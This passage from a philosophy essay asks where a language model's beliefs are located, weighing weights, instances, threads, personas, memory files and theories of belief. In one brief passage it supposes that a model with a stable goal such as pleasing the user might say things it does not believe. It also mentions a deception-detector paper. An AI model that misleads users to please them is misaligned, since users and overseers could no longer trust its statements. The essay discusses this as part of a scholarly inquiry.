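If the model (the architecture and its weights) is what has the belief, the question has no good answer. Training ended before the strike, so nothing in the weights favours Ana's answer over Ben's. We could say the model believes both things, or neither, but this would not help us predict what it will tell either of them.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers denies that we are talking to the model. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists three reasons he gives. First, a model is an abstract object, a mathematical function that could exist without any computer ever running it. Second, the model stays the same throughout a conversation, but whatever Ana is talking to has learned about the strike. Third, a model behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits everything it does.

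The last reason is weaker for some beliefs than for others. The same model puts the tower in Paris for Ana, Ben and almost everyone else, so it is natural to credit that belief to the model. Some philosophers write as if the model is what has beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and argue that the models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call ChatGPT a complete cognitive agent. But ChatGPT is a product, and someone could accept this claim and still wonder whether there is one agent or one for each conversation.

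The weights could also carry a belief without being the thing that has it, as a brain may carry a belief that the person has. So Chalmers can consistently hold both that a network encodes its standing beliefs in the weights and that we are not talking to the weights.

The next candidate is a running copy of the model on particular chips. It is physical and changes as it works. However, the company may process Ana's first message in New York, her second in Texas and her third in California. One chip may also work on many conversations at once, including Ben's. The chips therefore have the same problem as the weights, since they produce both answers, and they may also handle only part of either conversation.

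### Chalmers's thread

These difficulties are a reason to attribute the belief to the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation. A virtual instance continues when the computation moves to different chips, just as a phone call continues when the caller's train passes from one mast to the next. Ana and Ben are talking to different virtual instances, so no single bearer has contradictory beliefs about the strike.

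Chalmers thinks this is still not quite right, because some services switch models during a conversation, for example by sending easy messages to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons at length. If each instance belongs to one model, Ana may be talking to several things in turn without noticing. He therefore proposes the thread, a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes him as saying that one instance is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversational history as its context.

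On this account the successor relation works roughly like memory. Chalmers compares it with the television series *Severance*, in which a procedure divides an office worker's memories so that the person at work and the person at home know nothing of each other's lives. If memory and character make someone the same person over time, two people may share the worker's body, and Chalmers leans towards that view. By the same reasoning, Ana and Ben are talking to two agents that use the same weights and perhaps some of the same chips.

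Beckmann and Butlin set out the five standards by which Chalmers judges candidates for the thing we talk to. It should actually process the messages and produce the replies, last through the conversation, have coherent beliefs and desires, have the beliefs and desires it appears to have, and be a single unified system. The thread best meets the standard of lasting through a conversation, but it is less obviously unified, since it may be spread across several models and many machines. Chalmers claims only that threads have quasi-beliefs, meaning that we can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs.

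If Chalmers is right, "the model's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" refers to many beliefs, one for each thread that has it. These beliefs could still all have the same location, because every thread running on this model may rely on the same entries in the weights. The beliefs about the strike came from the conversations and changed no weights, so they cannot share a location in this way.

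### Does anything last through a conversation?

Jonathan Birch argues in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025) that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his example of a ten-exchange conversation that ten copies of a model in ten data centres might process. In his view, only a written record connects one step with the next. He compares this to a patient who sees a different doctor at each appointment, where passing on the notes does not turn the doctors into one person.

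Keeling and Street reply that the second doctor has different memories and habits from the first, while two copies of one model are functional duplicates. If the second doctor had exactly the first one's memories and dispositions, it would be much more plausible that the patient was dealing with the same mind. They concede that this reply does not cover conversations that move between different models.

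Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by looking at what passes between the steps. When a transformer processes a token, each attention layer computes vectors that later tokens can use, and the system stores them in the KV cache. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 connections to earlier tokens (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers.

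Some of what the model keeps in this way never appears in the text. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming line. A feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote the first word of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." If the service had switched to another model after "His hunger", the new model could not have used the old one's cache, because each model's vectors work only with its own weights. It would have had to process the text itself, and might have ended the line with "habit" instead.

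Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread because they think a change of model replaces so many belief-like and intention-like states at once that we should count two minds in succession. Moving to another server with the same model does not replace them this way, because the model processes the text again and reconstructs almost exactly the same activations.

Birch could reply that if the cache can always be rebuilt from the text and the weights, it adds no information to them. That seems correct, but successive steps with one model are much more closely connected than his doctors, who share only the notes. The steps share the text and all the weights.

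Whether a state belongs to the thread or the virtual instance may also depend on the state. If the service switches models after Ana pastes in her notice, the new model will read the notice and probably also tell her that the tower is closed. That belief survives the switch in some form, but an unwritten plan for the next sentence may not.

Congdon goes further and imagines a conversation in which two companies' models take turns producing single tokens. He has not tried it, but he expects the text would still be coherent, and he concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the level of single tokens. This is a stronger objection to the virtual instance than to the thread, since each model would still receive the whole history from the other. But it does suggest that coherent text is poor evidence for a single bearer. Congdon also mentions models that send each token to a different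 selection of internal blocks. This case is milder because, as Beckmann and Butlin point out, all the tokens still share the same attention layers, and every block adds its output to the same running sum.

### The character the model presents

A user can ask a model to play a tour guide who thinks that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The guide will then insist that the tower is there, but it seems wrong to say that the model has changed its mind. Murray Shanahan and others think such cases show how language models work in general. On their account, the model is a simulator that can produce any number of characters, and the helpful assistant is one of them.

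*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats talk with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe. If that is right, "the assistant believes that the tower is closed" is true in Ana's conversation just as "Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true in the stories. Nobody would look for Holmes's belief in Conan Doyle's brain, although something in that brain explains why Holmes talks as he does. Likewise, researchers could look for whatever makes the model write the assistant's lines without assuming it is a belief.

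Keeling and Street think that the characters are real and have minds, but that they arise between the user and the model, which predict each other. They contrast this with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which two friends play a queen and a bard. We can explain that game with the two players' minds, without adding minds for the queen and the bard. They argue that a conversation with a model has no such simpler explanation, so the character's mind is real and belongs to the whole exchange.

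This would put part of the bearer outside the computer. But suppose a script sent the model exactly the messages Ana would have sent. The model would compute the same activations and give replies with the same probabilities, even with nobody there to predict or interpret it. So it is hard to see why the belief about the strike should need Ana as well as her messages.

Developers have been trying to make one character the default. Beckmann and Butlin describe the "persona selection model" that Samuel Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah of Anthropic proposed in 2026. According to this model, a network that learns to predict human writing learns to infer what sort of person is writing and to continue the text as that person would. Later training preserves the network's range of characters but makes it much more likely to continue as a helpful assistant. Anthropic bases its training on a document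 called Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values that Claude should have.

On this account, honesty is a trait of the assistant. The network also writes a liar's words when a story includes one. A researcher trying to locate the model's honesty may therefore need to find both what makes the network play the assistant and what makes the assistant honest.

Beckmann and Butlin suggest two ways a character could be the bearer of a belief. An *instance-persona* is the part of one conversation during which a single character is active. A *model-persona* consists of all the mechanisms in a model that produce behaviour when that character is active, in any conversation. Their example is "Aura", Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious being that some users think has emerged from long conversations with a chatbot. If a conversation drifts from the assistant to Aura, it contains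 two instance-personas. If a user loses their account and later gets the same model to produce Aura again, the model-persona is the same.

An opponent can say that a character is more like a personality than a person. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, became rude and impulsive after an iron rod passed through his brain, yet most people think he survived. Beckmann and Butlin reply that we follow Gage's body through the change, and that a model has nothing that plays the same role. They find it harder to answer the point that Gage kept his memories, since Aura also has access to everything the assistant worked out earlier in the conversation.

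They also ran a small experiment on what sustains a character, using a single model, Qwen 3 32B. They took a conversation in which the model had come to speak as Aura and, without changing the text, shifted only the cached vectors from its own earlier replies towards the assistant. When they then asked "who are you?" ten times, the altered model always called itself a language model, while the unaltered one always called itself a "ghost in the machine". In this case, the character depended partly on stored activations that a reader of the conversation could not see.

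If the model-persona holds the belief, the conflict between Ana and Ben returns, because one assistant is talking to both of them and believes both that the tower is open and that it is closed. Beckmann and Butlin compare a similar case to a person who believes different things at different times. The assistant has separate branches with separate experiences, so its beliefs can differ between them. This seems reasonable, but it means we can't say what the assistant believes about the strike without saying in which conversation. The conversation is therefore the more useful bearer of this belief, though the model-persona fits better for honesty, which the assistant got from training and is meant to show to everyone.

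Asking the model can't settle which system has the belief. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) includes transcripts in which Claude first describes each instance of itself as a unique, one-time performance. When Shanahan tells it that he is talking to another Claude in a second window, it describes the two as parallel expressions of the same patterns. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) finds that telling an AI system to identify with its weights, a character or some other unit can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. A model's description of its own identity can therefore affect what it does, but it is weak evidence of which system has the belief.

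### Otto's notebook and the model's files

Even after we choose which system has a belief, we have to decide where that system ends. Andy Clark and David Chalmers raised this question about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down useful information in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition too, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. Because Otto relies on his notebook the way Inga relies on her memory, they conclude that his belief is partly in the notebook.

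"The Extended Mind" counts information in Otto's notebook among his beliefs, but does not extend this to everything a person could look up. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts what it says. He also accepted the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason, though the paper is less confident that this is necessary for belief.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that this confuses what a mind uses with what it is made of, because a process does not become part of a mind just by interacting closely with one. They hold that mental states have content of their own, whereas the marks in the notebook mean something only because people have agreed to use them that way. They also point out that human memory has characteristic patterns, such as recalling the first and last items on a list better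 than those in between, and that a notebook has none of these.

Language models use several kinds of text that someone might compare to the notebook.

- **System prompts**, the company's written instructions, are always available, and the model usually relies on them, but it did not write them or accept them earlier.
- **Retrieved documents** are pages that the model finds with a search engine. They are more like books in a library. The model has to look for them, and it may well distrust what it finds.
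- **Memory files** are notes that the system saves from one conversation and loads into later ones. They are the closest match to Otto's notebook, particularly if the model wrote them itself.

Suppose Ana's assistant saves the note "Eiffel Tower closed this week" and she logs off for the night. On Clark and Chalmers's view, the assistant may go on believing this overnight, and part of the belief is in the file. On Adams and Aizawa's view, the file only causes a belief to form when the model reads it the next morning. They would disagree about whether there is any belief to locate overnight. Both sides would expect changing the note to "open" to change what the assistant tells Ana in the morning, so someone who only wants to correct the assistant can ignore the dispute.

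The case for counting the text of a conversation in progress as part of the bearer is stronger than the case for counting Otto's notebook. Inga can remember an address without a notebook, but a running model can retain what Ana told it only through the text and the activations it computes from that text. Adams and Aizawa could still say that the text on its own is just words, and that only the activations could be a mental state. The belief about the strike would then be in the activations, even though the model needs the text to reconstruct them.

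### Content that depends on the surroundings

Hilary Putnam made a different claim, that meanings "just ain't in the head". In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is another substance, which he called XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth, identical except for the water in their bodies, both say "water". Putnam argued that the first is talking about H₂O and the second about XYZ, although nothing inside them explains the difference. Tyler Burge and others extended the argument to beliefs, and the resulting position is called externalism about content.

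We can make the same point about a language model without imagining another planet. Suppose Ana starts a conversation on Monday by writing "The tower is closed today", and starts a new one on Tuesday with the same words. If the system doesn't supply the date, the activations will be practically the same both times. Yet if the model comes to believe her, its first belief is about Monday and its second is about Tuesday. If the tower reopens on Tuesday, the first belief is true and the second is false, so they can't have the same content. Examining the weights and activations wouldn't show which belief is which.

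The beliefs can still have a location, just as the banknote is in the wallet. A particular pattern of activations at a particular layer could carry Ana's Monday belief, even though whether that belief is about Monday depends on when she typed the message.

Putnam's argument is therefore compatible with a vehicle that lies wholly inside the machine, whereas Clark and Chalmers place part of Otto's vehicle outside his body. They point out that in Putnam's cases the surroundings affect what a belief is about but don't guide behaviour at the time, while the notebook plays an active part in getting Otto to the museum.

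Putnam might have denied that a language model's states are about the Eiffel Tower at all. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he considers a machine that can converse like a person but has no sense organs, and argues that its word "apple" does not refer to apples. His earlier paper suggests a possible reply. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell them apart. Models learned the words "Eiffel Tower" from people who had seen the tower, and many models now process photographs as well. A researcher can find out which weights and activations the answer "Paris" depends on without settling this dispute, but calling them the vehicle of a belief about the Eiffel Tower assumes that the model's states are about the tower.

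## What theories of belief and desire imply about location

Two philosophers can agree that a language model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris but disagree about what a belief is. One may think it is an item stored inside the believer, and the other that it is a pattern in what the believer does or would do. This disagreement, which is much older than language models, matters here because a belief has a location inside the system if it is a stored item, but may not if it is a pattern in the system's behaviour.

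### Representationalism: a stored item with a job

Jerry Fodor held that to believe something is to have an inner representation with that content, which plays a certain role. He thought these representations were sentences in a "language of thought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a robot whose memory contains a machine-language sentence that translates as "the chemical formula for water is H₂O". When someone asks the robot which elements make up water, it retrieves the sentence, combines it with others and answers.

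A stored representation is a belief only if it is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and planning. Philosophers say such a representation is in the "belief box", though nobody thinks there is a literal box. An actor who has memorised the line "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" has stored it without believing it. If that sentence were in a system's "desire box", the system would try to make it true.

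On this theory, a belief is located wherever its vehicle is. If some set of weights represents that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the model draws on that representation to answer questions, plan trips and correct mistakes, then the belief is in those weights. Of all the theories, this one makes asking where a belief is most like asking where a physical object is.

But "belief" can mean either the stored item or the state of having it stored. The item has a location in the model, while the state belongs to the whole model, just as owning a passport is a fact about a person even though the passport is in a drawer. Finding the item also doesn't show that it is a belief, because the "belief box" stands for how an item is used, not where it is. A researcher would have to see how the rest of the network uses it.

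Fodor also argued that representations have parts. Anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi, which makes sense if both thoughts use the same parts in a different arrangement. If a model's representations work like this, its belief about the tower will share one part with its beliefs about the tower's height and another with its beliefs about the Louvre. Only the arrangement of the parts would be specific to that belief.

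Fred Dretske, another representationalist, thought an inner state represents something if its function is to track that thing. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so the magnets guide the bacteria down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. The magnets therefore represent the direction of safer water, and a biologist can locate them with a microscope. Dretske did not think the bacteria have beliefs, because he thought beliefs require many such systems working together, shaped partly by learning. So a representation can have an exact location in something that has no beliefs.

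The main objection concerns beliefs that a system can quickly derive and need not store, such as the model's belief that the tower is not in Oslo. Representationalists could say that this belief has no location, or that it is located wherever the Paris representation and the machinery for deriving consequences are. The second answer makes its location very large, because the same machinery would also be part of the location of countless other beliefs.

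How quickly a model can infer something is also a matter of degree. It takes one step to get from "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" to "the Eiffel Tower is not in Oslo", and a few more to conclude that the tower is over a thousand kilometres from Oslo. There is no sharp line between what the model already believes and what it could work out, particularly if it can write pages of reasoning before it answers, so even if every stored representation had an exact location, there would be no definite list of beliefs to locate.

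Other representationalists think that some inner representations are more like maps. A map that shows the tower in Paris thereby shows that it isn't in Oslo, so both beliefs are in the same place. One drawback, according to the encyclopedia, is that a map has to show a particular number of lakes, while the sentence "there are some lakes east of the mountain" leaves the number open. Maps also don't easily accommodate inconsistent beliefs. A model that put the same museum in two different cities, depending on how someone asked, would need either two maps or something other than a map.

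### Functionalism: whatever plays the role

Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects. They would define a hard drive the same way. It can be made of plastic or steel and use magnetism or lasers, as long as it stores data and returns it when the computer needs it.

The encyclopedia lists four causal connections that functionalists often associate with belief. For the Eiffel Tower, they come to something like this:

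- Good evidence that the tower is in Paris, such as seeing it there, usually causes the belief.
- Thinking about other beliefs from which it follows usually causes it too.
- Together with a desire to visit the tower, it usually causes an intention to go to Paris.
- When someone asks where the tower is, and the believer is willing to be sincere, it usually causes the answer "Paris".

Call this whole role $R$. The belief is then

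$$b = \text{the } x \text{ such that } R(x).$$

This looks circular, because $R$ mentions other beliefs and desires. David Lewis dealt with the problem in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), using a technique he took from Frank Ramsey. He imagined a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to commit a murder, and describes what each of them did to the victim and to one another. The story defines all three roles at once, and we later learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard filled them. In the same way, we can replace every mental term in a theory $T$ with a variable:

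$$\exists x_1 \ldots \exists x_n \; T(x_1, \ldots, x_n).$$

This means that there are states related to one another, to the system's inputs and to its behaviour as $T$ describes. The belief about the tower is whichever state has the role $T$ gives that belief. Looking for that state can have three outcomes.

**One thing plays the role.** The belief is that thing, and it is wherever that thing is.

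**Nothing plays the role.** Suppose one part of a network produces the answer "Paris", and a separate part sends visitors to Paris in travel plans. Neither part plays the belief's whole role. A functionalist could say that the belief is the two parts together, or that one of them comes close enough, since Lewis allowed for imperfect fits. If nothing comes close, the belief doesn't exist and so has no location. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that some neural networks have no such beliefs because of how they store information.

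**Several things play the role.** A network might contain two complete mechanisms, either of which would play the belief's whole role if the other failed. Similarly, two different trios might fit the detective's story. Lewis concluded in 1972 that the names "X", "Y" and "Z" would then refer to nobody, though one could also say that they refer indeterminately to both trios. Either way, nothing makes one mechanism, rather than the other, the belief's location.

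The main difficulty with this approach is that hardly anyone has written out $R$ in detail. Brian Loar did, and he gave more weight to perception and action than to inference and assertion. If different parts of a network handle answers and travel plans, that weighting could change which $x$ we find.

Functionalists can reply that people identify hard drives without a complete definition, because one component does nearly everything on any reasonable list of what a hard drive does. This is a good reply if something in the network does nearly everything on the list for a belief about the Eiffel Tower, which experiments would have to determine.

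### A glass and its molecular bonds

A wine glass is fragile, which means it tends to break when someone knocks it. The bonds between its atoms are too rigid to let them slide past one another the way atoms in a metal can, so a blow that would dent a spoon cracks the glass. Breaking when knocked is the role, and the bonded structure is the realizer. A biscuit is fragile too but has a different realizer.

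Two people who know all the same physics could disagree about where a glass's fragility is. One might say it is in the bonds, because they are why the glass breaks. The other might say that the glass is fragile but none of its bonds are.

Functionalists disagree in the same way. David Armstrong identified a disposition like brittleness with the structure responsible for it, and both he and Lewis identified a mental state with its realizer, meaning whatever plays that state's role. On their view, the belief about the tower is located wherever its realizer is. Hilary Putnam's functionalism of the 1960s identified a mental state with the condition of having something that plays the role. He described pain as a functional state of the whole organism. On Putnam's view, the belief is a condition of the whole model, and only its realizer has a location inside the model.

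Putnam's version makes it easy to say what two models have in common when both believe that the tower is in Paris, even if they work quite differently inside. Lewis replied that a single expression can pick out different things in different cases, as "the winning number" does in different lotteries.

This disagreement doesn't affect someone who wants to correct the model, because Armstrong, Lewis and Putnam would all tell them to look at the realizer. But "where is the belief?" can have two answers even when everyone agrees on what is happening in the network, because the answer depends on what the question means, as it does with the question about the tallest mountain.

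### Dispositionalism: a pattern without a compartment

Ryle thought that people who call a glass brittle are saying that it would shatter if something struck it, not describing anything hidden in it. He treated believing in much the same way.

The encyclopedia makes the view attractive with the example of Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, although we know almost nothing about what is in his head and he may not even have a brain.

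According to dispositionalists, a model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if it tends to say so, plan accordingly, draw the right conclusions and correct people who say it is in Rome. Schwitzgebel and other recent dispositionalists also include private reactions, such as feeling surprised on learning that the tower is elsewhere. These tendencies belong to the model as a whole, and only their causal basis, the part of the network that produces them, is located inside it.

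Even "the causal basis" may not pick out one place. Imagine a model with nine weights, in which three of the tendencies depend on different sets of them:

- Answering "Paris" depends on weights 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- Planning a trip depends on weights 3, 4, 5 and 6.
- Correcting someone who says Rome depends on weights 4, 7, 8 and 9.

If the causal basis of the belief is everything that any of these tendencies depends on, it is the whole model. If it is only what they all depend on, it is weight 4, which can't produce any of them by itself and may be needed for every sentence the model writes. This is a problem for anyone who wants to locate the belief in its causal basis, but not for a dispositionalist, who never claimed that the belief was inside the model.

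The classic objection to dispositionalism, from Roderick Chisholm, is that no particular behaviour follows from a belief alone. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry and thinks that umbrellas work. Similarly, a model playing a guide who thinks the tower is in Rome will say "Rome", even if the model itself believes otherwise. To describe the disposition correctly, we have to mention what the model is trying to do, which brings back the mental states that dispositionalists hoped to explain. Dispositionalists like Schwitzgebel accept this and give up defining belief purely in terms of outward behaviour.

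Dispositionalists also think their view does well with cases in between believing and not believing. The encyclopedia describes a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" without really understanding it, then gradually comes to know what it means. At some point we may want to say that the child half believes it. A dispositionalist can say that the child has some of the relevant dispositions and lacks others. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's improvements to the theory fail, and they dispute that dispositionalism has this advantage over representationalism.

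Suppose a model answers that the tower is in Paris but sometimes books hotels in Rome for people who want to see it. A dispositionalist can describe this as an incomplete pattern without explaining it further. A representationalist might suspect that the network contains two conflicting representations, one used in conversation and the other for bookings. Researchers could look for them, and if they found both, the representations would explain the mixed behaviour better than the dispositionalist's description does.

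### The chess program and its queen

Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics to calculate what its circuits will do. From the *design stance*, we rely on how its program is meant to work. From the *intentional stance*, we assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and we predict that it will make the best move. The intentional stance often works even if we have never seen the program.

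Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is hard to predict from its physical makeup or its design, but easy to predict with reasonable accuracy by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs is to be successfully interpretable in this way. Because the interpretation covers the behaviour of the whole system, it doesn't give each belief its own location.

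Dennett's best-known example, which also opens *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986), is a chess programmer's remark about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark is useful to an opponent, who can usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program means "I should get my queen out early".

Suppose one of the program's rules awards a point for every square that the moved piece could go to next. The program is playing White, and each side has advanced its king's pawn two squares. A knight move can score at most 5 points and a bishop move at most 9, but moving the queen to f3 scores 15. So unless another rule outweighs this one, the program will bring its queen out, even though the rule isn't specifically about queens.

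A chess program's belief that its queen should come out early seems to have no single location in its code. Deleting the rule that gives the queen a high score may stop the program from bringing it out early, but will also change how the program moves its knights and bishops. The high score comes partly from the rules of chess, which let the queen move further than the other pieces. The belief also depends on the programmer never having written a rule against exposing the queen too soon, and a missing rule isn't located anywhere in the code.

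A representationalist can say that the programmer was speaking loosely and the program has no such belief, or accept that some beliefs emerge from a system's workings without being represented in it. But someone who counts every belief-like pattern of behaviour as a belief has more or less become a dispositionalist or an interpretationist. According to Chandler's *On Being Inexplicit* (2000), such cases motivate Dennett's claim that beliefs and desires need not be internal states that cause behaviour.

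We may learn more from the example about honesty than about Paris. Training could give a model separate habits of reporting sources accurately, admitting ignorance and refusing to write false references. The model might then be honest overall, with a mechanism for each habit but nothing that represents honesty as a goal. Training could also produce a single mechanism behind all of these habits, and we could not tell which had happened by observing the model's honest behaviour.

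Dennett (1989), in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, points out that a neural network may still recognise dogs almost as well after a researcher disables a unit that is active whenever the subject is dogs and so looks like the network's symbol for them. If the researcher instead keeps such units and disables the ones whose activity seems meaningless, the network stops working. So a unit's activity can be an excellent sign that a network is dealing with dogs even if the network's knowledge of dogs is not stored in that unit.

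### Radical interpretation

If attributing beliefs is a kind of interpretation, it matters whether more than one interpretation can be correct. W. V. Quine raised this problem for language in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. They say "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, so the linguist translates the word as "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are its attached parts. Quine argued that a translation manual based on "rabbit parts" could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, if the linguist adjusted the translations of other words to match.

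Donald Davidson extended the problem to beliefs and desires, so his interpreter has to work out from behaviour alone what the speaker means, believes and wants. To make this possible, the interpreter follows a principle of charity and assumes that the speaker is mostly right and reasonably consistent. Lewis imagined starting instead with all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including what goes on in his brain, and working out from them what Karl believes, wants and means.

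Beliefs and desires are hard to separate because we infer each with the help of the other. A simple calculation shows how this can leave two interpretations tied. A traveller wants to see the Eiffel Tower and can take a train to Paris or to Rome. One interpreter thinks that she is 90 per cent confident the tower is in Paris, gives Rome the other 10 per cent, and values seeing the tower at 10 wherever it is. The expected values of the two trips are then

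$$\text{Paris: } 0.9 \times 10 = 9, \qquad \text{Rome: } 0.1 \times 10 = 1.$$

A second interpreter thinks that she considers the two cities equally likely, but values seeing the tower at 18 if it is in Paris and only 2 if it is in Rome:

$$\text{Paris: } 0.5 \times 18 = 9, \qquad \text{Rome: } 0.5 \times 2 = 1.$$

Both interpreters predict that she will take the train to Paris, and they will also agree about every other choice that depends on where the tower is. In general, expected value is a sum of terms $p(s)\,u(a,s)$, where $p(s)$ is the probability of a situation $s$ and $u(a,s)$ is the value of an action $a$ in that situation. We can replace $p$ with any other probabilities $q$ that are never zero where $p$ isn't, and replace $u$ with

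$$u'(a,s) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(a,s).$$

Since $q(s)\,u'(a,s) = p(s)\,u(a,s)$, every action keeps its expected value. The choices alone can't show which interpretation is right.

Charity favours the first interpretation, which gives the traveller an accurate belief and an ordinary desire. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks we can infer thoughts from behaviour in a more disciplined way than Dennett suggests, guided by fairly definite principles. But he adds that how determinate the attributions can be is a separate matter. Good principles may break only some of the ties between interpretations.

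If nothing settles whether the traveller is 90 or 50 per cent confident, then nothing settles where her 90 per cent confidence is. Looking inside her brain might help. Suppose one part responded only to evidence about where the tower is, and another only to how much she would enjoy seeing it. If the first part registered strong evidence for Paris, that would be a good reason to interpret her as 90 per cent confident rather than 50. Lewis's interpreter can use this evidence, though Davidson's can't. So the more internal evidence an interpretationist allows, the more the search for a belief resembles a functionalist's search for whatever plays the belief's role.

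### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block objected to defining intelligence by behaviour alone. He imagined programmers listing every sensible conversation up to a certain length and storing the list in a machine. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it would have no intelligence of its own. If so, we can't tell from conversation alone whether something thinks.

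This machine stores every reply at an exact location, with the answer to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" at one address and the answer to "Which city should I visit to see the Eiffel Tower?" at another. But the entries are not connected in a way that would make them expressions of one belief, so changing the first answer to "Rome" would leave the second unchanged. A functionalist can deny that the machine believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, because nothing in it plays the whole role of that belief.

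Interpretationists can reply that such a machine is impossible in practice. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, estimate that a table of GPT-3's outputs for every possible input would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, possible texts of just 20 tokens. Even if only one in a trillion made sense, about $10^{82}$ would remain, which is still more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms.

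This shows that a language model is a different kind of system from Block's, though it doesn't refute Block, who was asking what intelligence is, not what engineers can build. A model with billions or trillions of weights can't have a separate entry for each text, so it has to use the same weights for many of them. Some of what produces "Paris" in answer to one question may therefore also produce it in answer to others, and researchers can look for this shared part. The same part may also help to answer questions unrelated to the tower.

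### Applying the theories to language models

Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether language models have beliefs and desires into two parts. One is whether models represent the world. They argue that models meet five conditions drawn from philosophical theories of representation: their internal states carry information about the world, help cause what the models write, support recognisable reasoning, have a structure that matches what they represent, and result from a process of selection, namely training.

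The other part is whether models are disposed to act in a way that makes sense of attributing beliefs and desires to them. Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about this, mainly because small changes in wording can make a model behave very differently. They suggest that each session may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. If each session has its own agent, we should look for the belief in the processing of that particular conversation. If the model has one stable goal, a more stable belief may lie behind conflicting answers, and the answers could mislead anyone trying to find it.

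Models that write and run code provide better evidence of goals, because they make plans, test the results and try again. Goldstein and Levinstein still see reasons for doubt, because the user sets the goal, each session starts afresh, and a model's training and instructions may leave it with competing tendencies. The point about sessions is weaker for systems that keep memory files between them.

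They think the matter is easier for representationalists than for interpretationists because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model. This is an advantage over brain science. But researchers still have to work out which of the numbers represent anything and what those representations do.

Like Chalmers, Goldstein and Levinstein place a model's standing representations in its weights and its active ones in its activations. They also consider Grace Helton's argument that nobody believes something unless they can revise it in response to strong evidence. A model's weights stay fixed after training, but the model can change its mind within a conversation. If Helton is right, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, a model could have active beliefs but no standing ones. Its weights would contain a representation that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but the model would have no belief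 about the tower to locate until someone started a conversation.

Chalmers tries to avoid some of these disputes by using less demanding notions. Whether a system has quasi-beliefs depends only on how we can interpret its behaviour, so knowing that it has them doesn't help us decide where in the system to look. He also proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", which need not be mental states. Even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. In an old mechanical thermostat, both are easy to locate, because a metal strip bends with the temperature and a dial sets the target. States much simpler than human beliefs can therefore have clear locations, at least when an engineer has given each state its own part.

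Chalmers's thought logger would work from facts about an AI system's computation, and perhaps its surroundings. His sample log for a chess program includes the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes the tower is in Paris arguably also believes it is in Paris or on the Moon, and so on without end. He suggests recording only active attitudes, or the most significant ones, or those that match a query.

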